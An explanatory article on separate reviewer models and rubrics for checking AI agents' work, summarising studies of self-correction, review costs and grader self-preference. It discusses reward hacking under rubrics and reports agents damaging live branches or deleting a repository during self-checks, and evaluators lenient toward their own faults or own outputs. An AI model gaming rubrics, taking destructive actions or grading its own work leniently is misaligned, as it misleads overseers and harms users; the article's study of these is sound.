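# Separate Reviewers and Rubrics for Checking the Work of AI Agents

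## Generators, reviewers and rubrics

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads files or web pages, runs commands, takes in the results and picks its next action until a stopping condition is met. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish an agent, which has tools and memory around the model, from a bare model that someone calls once. They call the machinery around the model the harness.

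Agents write software patches, research briefs and financial models, often faster than people can read them. Developers therefore have a second model check the work, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. The model or agent that produces the work is the generator (also called the policy, executor or author in papers), and evaluator is the general term for the model that checks it. Ordinary code can do some of the checking, for instance by running a test suite. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends code wherever it works, which leaves model evaluators for what code can't check.

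### One loop, step by step

*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a tutorial for Anthropic's agent platform, includes the record of one complete loop. The generator had to write a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars in the United States. The brief had to cover seven topics and cite at most six sources, each with a word-for-word quotation.

When the generator finished a draft, the platform started an evaluator on the same underlying model but with its own context window (the text available to a model while it works). That window contained the rubric and the brief but none of the generator's reasoning. The rubric was much narrower than the task. For what the task called "named-operator economics", the rubric required a charging company's net income or loss from its latest annual or quarterly report, cited to the regulatory filing itself.

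The first draft met five of the seven coverage criteria. It described demand charges (fees for peak power use) without giving a figure, and it took a company's net loss from a news site. These findings went back to the generator, which added a figure of $20 per kilowatt and found a document on the regulator's website for the net loss. The evaluator rejected that document too, because it was a press release the company had filed as an exhibit. On the third pass the generator cited the company's annual report, and the evaluator accepted the brief. The run took about thirteen minutes.

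On this platform, according to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, such a loop ends when the evaluator finds every criterion met or when the number of rounds reaches a cap, which is three by default and twenty at most. It also ends if the rubric doesn't fit the task or the user interrupts. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, treats the stopping rule as a design choice separate from the choice of evaluator. The two interact, though. If the loop stops at the first "satisfied", an evaluator that is too lenient ends it with the bad version still in place, while one that is too strict adds an extra round.

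The evaluator in this example did a fresh-session review, which means it worked in a new session and had not seen the conversation in which the generator made the brief. In self-review, the generator checks its own work in the same session. In cross-model review, a different model checks the work, usually one from another developer. Nowicki and Bhat argue that a generator with the rubric in its own prompt would still be grading itself and would not reopen a page it had already cited. That is plausible, but one run with no comparison can't establish it.

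### Finding faults and giving scores

Evaluators do two jobs that people often confuse. A reviewer inspects finished work and reports what is wrong with it, and a grader scores work against stated criteria. The charging-station evaluator was mainly a grader, though its explanations included some reviewing. Unlike a grader, a reviewer isn't limited to stated criteria, so it can report faults that nobody foresaw. Without guidance, though, it puts effort into trivial points of style and problems outside the task, so Nowicki and Bhat advise telling the evaluator what to ignore.

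A score, in turn, has two uses. One is to decide whether to accept a piece of work. The other is to steer what the generator does next, which is the use that Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) describes: one model call writes, another returns feedback, and the cycle repeats. Anthropic recommends that pattern where feedback demonstrably improves the output and a model is able to supply the feedback. A mistaken score does different harm in each case. If it only decides acceptance, one bad piece gets through or one good piece gets thrown out. If it steers, the generator moves toward the mistake. (The line blurs when a developer generates fifty versions and keeps the one with the highest score. No single version responds to the score, but the selection favours whatever the evaluator overrates.)

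### Counting hits and misses

In an invented example, an agent produces ten pieces of work, four faulty and six correct. A reviewer flags four of the ten, as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty (4) | 3 | 1 |
| Correct (6) | 1 | 5 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer flags, here three out of four, or 75%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct pieces that the reviewer rejects, here one out of six, or about 17%.

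The generator then revises the four flagged pieces. It repairs two of the three faulty ones, meaning that it makes them correct, but fails on the third. It also damages the correct piece, meaning that its revision makes the piece wrong. The number of correct pieces therefore rises from six to seven, a smaller gain than a recall of 75% might suggest.

The balance depends heavily on how good the generator was to begin with. If only four pieces in a hundred are faulty and the rates stay the same, the reviewer catches three and the generator repairs two. But the reviewer also wrongly rejects sixteen of the ninety-six correct pieces, and if revision breaks all of those, the number of correct pieces falls from ninety-six to eighty-two.

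This counting assumes that somebody knows which pieces are really faulty, and finding out takes some care. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluation gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a successful booking. A reviewer that reads only that message hasn't checked whether the reservation exists in the database, which is what matters. The guide also describes a real case of false rejection. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grading marked 96.12 as wrong when the expected answer was 96.124991 and further digits. After repairs to the tasks and grading, and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%.

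### Why a rubric is only a proxy

Nobody can write down everything that makes a piece of work good. The charging-station rubric had no criterion for whether the brief was readable or its conclusions sound, so a brief with full marks could still fail on either. Akhbari formalizes this by treating true quality as an ideal function that no one can compute and the evaluator as a computable substitute. The difference between them is the "proxy-quality gap". The proxy score is the score that the generator is pushed to raise. To find out whether it still tracks quality, researchers compare it with a reference score from a stronger or independent judge, and they use the reference score only for checking. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, for example, use a panel of three leading models as their reference, though they say that the panel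 isn't ground truth either.

This general difficulty is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Reward hacking is raising a proxy score while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. In model training, this tends to happen late. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that a high proxy score goes with real quality early on, but further optimisation pushes the model toward unusual outputs, where superficial features dominate the score.

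Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen with rubrics. The grader may credit a criterion that the work doesn't meet, or the grader may be right about every criterion but the rubric may leave out something important. The second leads to rubric-shaped output, which is work that meets the listed criteria while the qualities missing from the list stagnate or decline. Rubrics can include presence criteria, which reward work for containing something, such as a dosage or a cost figure, and absence criteria, which penalise faults such as falsehood or padding. A rubric with only presence criteria gives the generator no reason to leave anything out.

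Wang and Huang (2026) prove a version of this in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Suppose quality has several dimensions and the evaluation covers only some of them. The developer values dimension $i$ with weight $w_i$, and the evaluation rewards each covered dimension with weight $r_i$. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 expresses how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then acts as if a covered dimension had weight $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$ and an uncovered one only $(1-\lambda)w_i$. Because the agent's effort is limited, putting more into one dimension leaves less for the others, and the uncovered dimensions never get more effort than they would under the ideal division and typically get less. The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that employees likewise shift effort toward the tasks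 an employer can measure.

The theorem predicts where quality will suffer, but it can't show whether a given evaluator does more good than harm. It compares the agent with an ideal one, and in the model an agent that ignored the evaluation ($\lambda = 0$) would already divide its effort perfectly. Real generators wouldn't, which is why people evaluate them.

### Training on a score, and revising within a run

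A score can change a generator in two different ways. The more lasting one is reinforcement learning, which alters the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In Manning's textbook chapter *Reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers to a set of prompts, a second model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly in response. According to a University of Queensland textbook, an action becomes more probable if it turned out well and less probable if it turned out badly. Over many repetitions, high-scoring behaviours become dominant, even if the model never sees the scoring criteria.

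In mathematics and programming, the score can come from a known answer or a set of tests. Elsewhere, developers have used models of human preference, and more recently rubrics. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) also describes preference models as proxies for the true objective. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) summarises the common way to use rubrics, in which developers write criteria for each prompt, a model grades the answer on every criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

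Revision inside a running loop does not change the generator's weights, although some newer systems do update weights during use. The findings enter the generator's context as text, and the generator uses them to write a new version. The effect disappears when the session ends, as Chen and colleagues note, unless the harness saves notes or instructions for later sessions. The charging-station generator got two sets of findings in plain English, whereas a model in training gets a great many bare numbers. In both cases, though, the generator is optimizing for the evaluator's verdict, so Goodhart's law can apply.

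### Why people began to separate the roles

Researchers initially hoped that one model could both produce work and check it. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of that research, traces this hope to the hypothesis that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. If so, a model should be able to improve its answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this by having models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The size of the loss depended on the wording of the review prompt. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4-Turbo lost 3.5 points with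 one prompt and half a point, or one question in a sample of 200, with another.

Huang and colleagues found that earlier papers had reported gains because their experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a right answer was never revised and could not be made wrong. Under that rule, GPT-4 rose to 97.5%. Without it, GPT-3.5 turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse on the mathematics problems. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found in *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, But Can Correct Them* that the models could correct a mistake once told where it was but were bad at finding it, which is a reason to treat finding mistakes as a separate job.

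These results are from old models, and later findings are less negative. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that every model tested could recover from some errors planted in its reasoning, though all but one still lost accuracy. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that self-correction improves performance on complex reasoning tasks, but that for models already trained to reason at length, the gains are limited and take a lot of time. According to Chen and colleagues, almost every new system in their survey bases its critique on some outside signal, such as running the code or looking up a source.

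None of this proves that a second model helps. Huang and colleagues also had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers, which scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over the same number of responses scored 88.2%. The self-reviewing models lacked a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a separate reviewer may or may not have one. The two things to find out about any such arrangement are therefore whether the evaluator finds errors that would otherwise remain, and whether its score still tracks quality once the generator starts working toward that score.

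## Deciding whether to add a separate reviewer

A developer who wants checks on an agent's work can try three things before paying for a second model to review it. The simplest is a line in the agent's instructions telling it to test what it makes. The harness can also insert reminders while the agent works, or use a completion gate, which stops the agent when it tries to finish and makes it review its own work. In a direct comparison of these three methods and a separate reviewer, some of the gates cost more than the reviewer did.

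Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, made that comparison with 17 designs and seven coding models, none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They took tasks from two automatically graded benchmarks: Terminal-Bench, which has command-line jobs such as setting up a web server, and SWE-bench Verified, which has real problems from open-source software projects. They planned for each model to attempt each task three times under each design. On their own, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks.

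### How the four options work

The instructions were a short paragraph telling the agent to run its changes as a user would, read the real output, and not count rereading the code as evidence. In one design the paragraph was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and in another it was at the end of the user's request.

Zhang and colleagues found that in unaided runs, agents rarely tested as they went. Depending on the model, only 6% to 14% of the turns in which an agent edited a file were followed by a recognisable check before the next edit. So in three designs, the harness inserted a reminder to run the work, either after each edit or every third turn, up to four times per run.

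Eight designs used completion gates. The mildest prompted the agent to reread its changes, and others prompted it to run them. In the harshest, the harness sent a message that an automated check had found the task incomplete, although no check had been run and the message was sent regardless of the state of the work. Some gates could also trigger early, once the agent had used 80% of its time, to leave time for repairs.

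In the last four designs, a reviewer checked the finished work. The reviewer was always the cheap model Qwen3.7-Plus, running in a fresh session. It was given the task and a command line in the agent's live sandbox (the isolated computer where the agent had worked). It could run anything there but was not allowed to change the work. The reviewer first wrote its own weighted checklist from the task, then had to test each item by running the work and report what it saw. If it objected, the harness passed its findings to the agent and accepted the agent's next version without a second review.

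In two of these four designs, the reviewer saw only the agent's changes. In the other two, it also saw the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's reasoning, messages and actions. Within each pair, one reviewer worked from the task alone, while the other also collected the agent's claims and tried to disprove them.

### What each option gained

The table shows the change in tasks solved, in percentage points, averaged over the seven models. Costs are multiples of the unaided agent's cost and include the review and the revisions after it.

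| Design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost (Terminal-Bench; SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt | +3.3 | +3.9 | 1.08; 0.94 |
| Instructions in the user's request | +1.2 | −1.1 | 1.03; 0.93 |
| Reminders (three designs) | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12; 0.85–0.89 |
| Gate: early request to recheck | +4.8 | +4.1 | 1.13; 1.20 |
| Gate: rejection (three designs) | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76; 1.48–1.56 |
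| Separate reviewer (four designs) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25; 1.00–1.04 |

Instructions and reminders cost almost nothing, and on SWE-bench they saved money. Their effect depends on where the text goes. On SWE-bench, the same after-edit reminder raised the score by 3.6 points as a system message but lowered it by 0.3 points as a user message.

The gate that only asked the agent to reread its changes barely helped (+0.7 and +0.5), which fits the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that models are poor at finding their own mistakes by looking again. Rejection did better but cost one and a half to nearly two times as much. Zhang and colleagues advise against completion gates in general for this reason.

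Review gained the most on Terminal-Bench and cost little on either benchmark. The cost was low partly because Qwen3.7-Plus costs $0.30 per million input tokens, compared with $1.79 for the two larger Qwen models. A reviewer also sends work back to the agent only when it finds a problem, while a rejection gate sends back everything that reaches it.

The average gain from review on SWE-bench depends partly on one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which gained between 13.8 and 20.7 points. Without it, the best review design averages a gain of 4.8 points across the other six models, while the best gate (early rejection) averages 6.7. Excluding it changes little on Terminal-Bench, where the best review design gains 9.9 points and the best gate gains 7.1. So the evidence that review catches more than self-checking comes mainly from Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench, the main argument for a reviewer is that it's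 cheaper.

The rejection gate, a control that carries no information about the work, still gained four to six points on SWE-bench. Some of the reviewer's gain could therefore come from sending the agent back to work, regardless of what the reviewer found. That can't explain all of the gain, because in some runs the finding itself clearly produced the improvement.

### A case where the finding mattered

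One Terminal-Bench task was to rewrite a COBOL program in Python so that the new version produced identical files. The program processed transactions between accounts. Qwen3.7-Max wrote the Python version, tried it on valid and invalid transactions, and declared the job done.

The reviewer then tested a transaction record with a shortened amount field, which the agent hadn't tried. This pushed an account's balance below zero. The Python program wrote the balance with a minus sign, but the COBOL program kept it in an unsigned field, which has no room for one. The Python file was 103 bytes and the COBOL file 102, and in a fixed-width record one extra character shifts everything after it. The agent reproduced the difference, changed its program's number formatting, and got byte-identical output in its tests. The external grader passed the program. In the paired run without a reviewer, the agent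 compared its output with COBOL's on its own test cases and declared success, but its program failed the external grading.

A correct finding helps only if the agent has time to fix the problem. On a different task, GLM-5.2's reviewer showed that the program's cleanup code never finished after a cancellation, but the run hit its 45-minute limit before the agent had completed a repair. Anyone who adds a reviewer needs to allow time for revision as well as review.

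Self-checking can also cause damage. When one gate prompted Kimi-K2.7-Code to test a web deployment, the model pushed test content to the live branches and left it there, failing a task that it passed in the unaided run. Under the initial instructions, Qwen3.7-Max deleted a repository to prepare for another test and lost the deployment script along with it. A reviewer without permission to change the work shouldn't cause this kind of accident, although the agent can still break something while acting on the reviewer's findings.

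### Visual work, and more than one review

Automatic graders can't judge whether a game is fun or a poster looks good, so Zhang and colleagues used human raters for 18 visual and interactive tasks, including a playable Breakout game, a sales data explorer and a 3D lamp configurator. For each task, raters from an internal company data team compared each design's result with the unaided agent's, without knowing which was which. A design's net preference score is the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost.

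The agent scored 3.2 points lower with either instructions or reminders than it did unaided, and 2.7 points higher with an early recheck. With reviewers who saw only the changes, it scored 21.2 points higher than unaided, or 23.8 if the reviewers had to look at the rendered result. When reviewers also saw the trajectory, the gain was 13.2 points, or 21.6 if they had to look at the rendered result.

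But Qwen3.8-Max raises all four of these averages, with net preferences between 71 and 92 points. For the other six models, the averages are about 11 points for changes only, 13 with a required look, 4 for the trajectory, and 10 for the trajectory with a required look. Review still beats everything else on average, but by a much smaller margin.

On this evidence, giving the reviewer the trajectory doesn't seem worth the extra cost. With the trajectory, gains were larger on Terminal-Bench (8.4 and 9.5 points, against 5.9 and 6.9 with the changes only), but results were mixed on SWE-bench (6.1 and 3.9, against 5.1 and 6.6) and weaker on the visual tasks. The reviewer also cost 29% to 43% more on the two coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the reviewer the task and the changes by default.

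They also tried more reviewing on Terminal-Bench, either by repeating the review after each revision or by having several reviewers look at the same version separately. In all these runs, the reviewer saw the changes and tried to disprove the agent's claims.

| Setting | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two reviewers | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
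| Four reviewers | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| Four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

Reviewing cost about the same with four reviewers as with four rounds, roughly $0.14 per attempt. The agent's own cost differed because it may revise after every round, but revises only once when four reviewers pool their findings.

Based on these figures, the first review costs roughly $1 to $1.60 per extra task solved. Going from one reviewer to four adds 15 cents per attempt and solves about three more tasks in a hundred, so each extra success costs about $5. Going from one round to four costs nearly $9 per extra success. Extra reviewing doesn't help every model. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%.

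### How much weight the comparison can bear

The task sets are small, with 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 from SWE-bench. For a single model, one run is worth more than a percentage point. Averages over seven models are steadier, but chance alone could still move them by two or three points, so the ranking among the four review designs doesn't mean much. Nor are the tasks a random sample. Zhang and colleagues picked them to cover a range of difficulty, partly by looking at how unaided agents did, and made sure to include tasks with room for improvement. A developer whose agent already succeeds nearly every time should expect less. (Picking tasks by earlier results can also flatter every design a little, because some of the tasks that looked hard were merely unlucky.)

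The review designs differed from the gates in several ways at once. The reviewer had a fresh context, was a different model, and had long instructions to build a checklist and test every item. Any of these could have produced the gain, so the result doesn't prove that independence works. The comparison did not include the generator's own model reviewing in a fresh session with the same instructions.

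In a larger experiment, having an agent check its own actions cost much more and barely changed the share of tasks solved. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and checked single actions before the agent carried them out. In one arm, the agent proposed three actions at every step and chose among them itself. With MiniMax-M2.7, this solved 75.3% of tasks, against 75.5% with no checking, at 3.35 times the cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it solved 72.7%, against 72.6% with no checking, at four times the cost.

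In another arm, a small separate model scored each proposed action and requested alternatives only when the score was low, which happened at fewer than 4% of steps. MiniMax-M2.7 then solved 77.2% at 1.09 times the cost, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74.3% at 1.13 times. Zou and colleagues count the small model's running cost as zero. The gains of about 1.7 points aren't much larger than the spread of around a point in the figures, so they are suggestive at best. In a preliminary test, checking only the closing steps of a task gave 76.6% at 1.29 times the cost, while checking every step gave 76.0% at 2.32 times. Checks at regular intervals didn't bring the same benefit. These results give some support for putting a single review at the end.

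### Anthropic's application builds

Benchmark tasks of this kind are short. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which agents spent hours building whole applications. Rajasekaran had already used a generator and an evaluator to improve web page designs, and he added a third agent, a planner, for complete software.

The planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The generator then built the application in stages, one feature at a time. Before writing code for each stage, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator criticised the proposal, and the two went back and forth until they agreed on a contract. The contracts were detailed, with 27 criteria for the level editor alone in one case. After each stage was built, the evaluator opened the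 running application in a browser, clicked through it as a user would, and scored it for product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below a fixed threshold, the stage failed and the generator received the evaluator's findings.

Rajasekaran gave this system and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. The full system took six hours and cost $200, more than 20 times as much.

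The single agent's program looked reasonable when he opened it, but the game didn't work. Characters appeared on the screen, but nothing responded to the controls because the code connecting the characters to the running game was broken. He could play the full system's version, although his character overlapped with a platform after jumping onto it, and he got stuck behind a wall too high to jump.

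The evaluator's reports were precise enough for the generator to act on directly. In one, the evaluator found that a tool that should have filled a rectangle with tiles placed them only at the start and end of the drag. In another, it found that the delete key did nothing because the program required two selections but a click made only one.

The comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect. The full system also had a planner, a specification with 16 features, and a much larger budget, and each system was run only once. Nobody tried a single agent with a $200 budget, or the planner and generator without the evaluator. The reports do show that the evaluator caught real faults in the generator's work.

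In early runs, the evaluator would find a real fault, then reason that it was minor and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs, found where its judgment differed from his, and rewrote its instructions. He repeated this several times before the grading seemed reasonable to him, and even then bugs in deeply nested features got through. He thinks it is much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. He may well be right, but the $200 doesn't include the work he put into tuning the evaluator.

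#### A stronger generator changes the answer

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the stages and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The generator now handled many tasks well alone that had needed the evaluator with Opus 4.5, and for those the evaluator was "unnecessary overhead". It still helped with the parts at the edge of what the generator could do.

A music production program for the browser gives an idea of how a separate evaluator helps and how much it costs. The first build took just over two hours. The evaluator then reported that several core features could be seen but not used: users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the instruments had no panels. After the second build, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. The spending breaks down as follows.

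| Phase | Cost |
|---|---|
| Planning | $0.46 |
| First build | $71.08 |
| Three reviews | $10.39 |
| Two rebuilds after review | $42.77 |
| Total | $124.70 |

The reviews came to about 8% of the bill and the rebuilding to about 34%. On Terminal-Bench, the agent's revisions also accounted for the difference in cost between four rounds and four reviewers. A developer who budgets only for the reviewer's tokens will badly underestimate the total. The reviews could only cover what the evaluator could perceive. Claude can't hear, so the feedback did little for the music.

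Other parts of a harness go out of date in the same way. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit, so engineers made the harness clear the context and start again. Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem, so the resets had become useless. But a separate evaluator seems to stay useful on hard tasks. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), agents succeeded up to 10 points more often with a separate grader and a rubric than in an ordinary prompting loop, and the hardest problems benefited most. That figure is a maximum from a product announcement, and the typical gain may have been smaller, but the direction agrees with Rajasekaran's experience.

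### What review costs in ordinary use

Deeper reviews cost much more. Zhang and colleagues' reviewer cost a few cents per attempt. The service in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* uses a team of agents to review each proposed change to a codebase and check one another's findings. Each review generally costs $15 to $25 and takes about 20 minutes on average. At Anthropic, the service produced findings on 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues each, but on only 31% of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5.

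Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but the true rate of false alarms could be higher because an engineer who disagrees with a finding may just ignore it. Small changes aren't always safe to skip. The service caught a single-line change that would have broken the login system of a live service, and the engineer said they wouldn't have noticed the problem.

Many reviews turn up nothing useful. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) had coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic review each other's answers to 20 questions about a real codebase. Eight of the 20 reviews contained at least one finding that mattered. With so few cases, the true share of useful reviews could be anywhere from 19% to 64%, and a model rather than a person judged which findings mattered. The twelve reviews without such a finding weren't necessarily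 a waste, because nobody yet knows how to tell in advance which reviews to skip.

Xu and Chen's more useful finding was that their own software could record a failed review as a clean one. In a test, the software delivered only 1% of the material to the reviewer, the reviewer replied that all was well, and the software counted this as a completed review. It also counted a review as completed when the reviewer's process crashed after printing a verdict. They found this second fault after a follow-up study had begun. The software hadn't stored enough information to show which reviews were affected, so they set aside 25 finished observations and started again. A developer whose software had the same faults could look at months of clean reviews and conclude that the reviewer was unnecessary, or that the work was fine.

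### A rule for deciding

The earlier count of repairs and damage turns into a formula. Let $p$ be the share of the generator's work that is faulty, $r$ the reviewer's recall and $f$ its false rejection rate. Let $s$ be the share of flagged faulty pieces that revision repairs, and $d$ the share of wrongly rejected pieces that revision damages. For each piece of work, the reviewer then adds on average

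$$G = p\,r\,s - (1-p)\,f\,d$$

correct pieces. If a review costs $c$ and a revision costs $k$, the total cost per piece is

$$C = c + \bigl[p\,r + (1-p)\,f\bigr]k.$$

Adding the reviewer is worthwhile if $V \times G$ is greater than $C$, where $V$ is what one more correct piece is worth.

With the rates from the invented example of ten pieces ($r = 3/4$, $f = 1/6$, $s = 2/3$, $d = 1$), $G$ is zero when a quarter of the work is faulty. If less than a quarter is faulty, this reviewer makes the work worse overall, even if it's free. But the threshold depends heavily on how often revision damages work that was wrongly rejected. If it damages only one in five of those pieces, the reviewer helps overall when more than about 6% of the work is faulty.

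Few developers know these rates beforehand, but they can measure $G$ directly. The first step is to add reminders after edits and a short verification instruction in the system prompt, since these take almost no time or money. The next is to run the agent on a few dozen of its real tasks for which somebody can establish the right result. If it nearly always succeeds and a failure would do little harm, there is no reason to add a separate reviewer.

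If the agent alone often fails, it makes sense to add one inexpensive reviewer at the end that sees the task and the changes, can run the work, and leaves time for a repair. The developer should then compare the results with those of the agent alone and, ideally, with those of an agent that the harness sends back once without any findings. If sending the work back without findings does just as well, the findings aren't helping, and the developer can choose between the two on price. Going by the Terminal-Bench figures, more reviewers or rounds make sense only if another success is worth several dollars. For a login or payment system, where $V$ is very large, even a $25 review of a one-line change can be reasonable.

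The measurement has to count failed reviews separately from clean ones, and it is no longer valid once the generator changes. A new model usually lowers $p$, so a reviewer that was worth running with the old model may add too little to justify running it with the new one, or may even make the results worse overall.

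## Choosing the reviewer and what it is shown

People often call a reviewer "independent" without saying what it is independent of. A developer can separately choose whether to start a new session for the review, whether to use a different model, and what the reviewer can read. A new session is meant to keep the generator's earlier reasoning out of the review, and a different model is meant to know things the generator doesn't. Withholding information is meant to make the reviewer examine the work instead of relying on the generator's account of it. Zhang and colleagues changed several of these factors at once in their comparison.

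### A new session

The best evidence for reviewing work in a new session comes from an experiment that changed only where the work appeared in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for SWE-bench problems and rate how likely each patch was to be correct, then used the benchmark's tests to check which patches worked. When a patch appeared in a new conversation as something the user had supplied, a working patch outscored a failing one in about 99% of pairs. That fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same response. The change mostly inflated the ratings of failing patches, which a reviewer is meant to catch.

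In a related test on insecure code, Khullar and colleagues told models in a fresh conversation that a patch was either their own or another model's. This hardly changed the average risk ratings, which typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. A developer therefore needs to start a new conversation for the review, but doesn't need to hide who wrote the patch.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found a similar effect with planted errors. On average, 14 open models without reasoning training were 64.5% less successful at correcting an error in their own turn than the same error in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, so the models evidently had the knowledge but weren't using it. But when the errors were ones that models had really made and left uncorrected, presenting them as someone else's led the models to catch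 only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The model may lack the knowledge to recognise many of the rest, and a new session can't supply it.

#### Fresh sessions against self-review

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared whole reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), and each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. For example, a business-day calculator counted Saturdays, and a script credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created. The same model then reviewed the work three times under each of four conditions.

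Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the reviewer's findings that are real errors:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. In the earlier example of ten pieces of work with four faulty ones, a reviewer that flagged all ten would have 100% recall but 40% precision, so its F1 would be 57%.

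| Review by the same model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The new session clearly beat a second review in the old one, so it is the better choice for a developer who has already run one self-review and wants another look. But it was not significantly better than a single self-review in the old session, and it came first in only one of the three runs.

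That narrower result also has weaknesses. The new sessions wrote their reviews in English and the old ones in Korean, while the scoring program compared keywords with a Korean answer key. Song also withdrew a stronger claim made in the first version of the paper. In one run of the single self-review, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song couldn't confirm that a model had produced them and excluded the run. With that run included, the new session would have been significantly better than all three alternatives. Khullar and colleagues' experiment is the stronger reason to use a new session, although it measured ratings rather than how many faults a reviewer finds.

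### A different model

A model keeps the same knowledge and habits in a new session, so it may still favour its own work and be unable to detect the errors it tends to make.

#### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than the output deserves. A list of yes-or-no criteria might seem to rule it out, but Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found otherwise. Twelve models graded one another's answers and their own. To avoid confusing self-preference with general leniency, they looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and compared how often the grader wrongly passed it:

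$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{rate of wrong passes for the grader's own answers}}{\text{rate of wrong passes for unrelated models' answers}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming problems, where each criterion was a single hidden test, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio sounds worse than it is, because GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A grader that rarely passes other models' failures will have a high ratio even if it passes few of its own.

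It's also unclear how much of this is favouritism. If GPT-5 misses a bug while writing a program, it will probably miss the same bug while grading, no matter who wrote the code. To check whether GPT-5's failures were simply harder to judge, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how well all twelve graders did on them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and was zero in the easiest. General difficulty is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the bugs could still be hard for GPT-5 in particular.

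*Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that rewriting different models' answers in a uniform style reduces self-preference, so part of that preference seems to depend on style. Rewriting won't help a reviewer that doesn't know the right answer, so that problem needs a different remedy.

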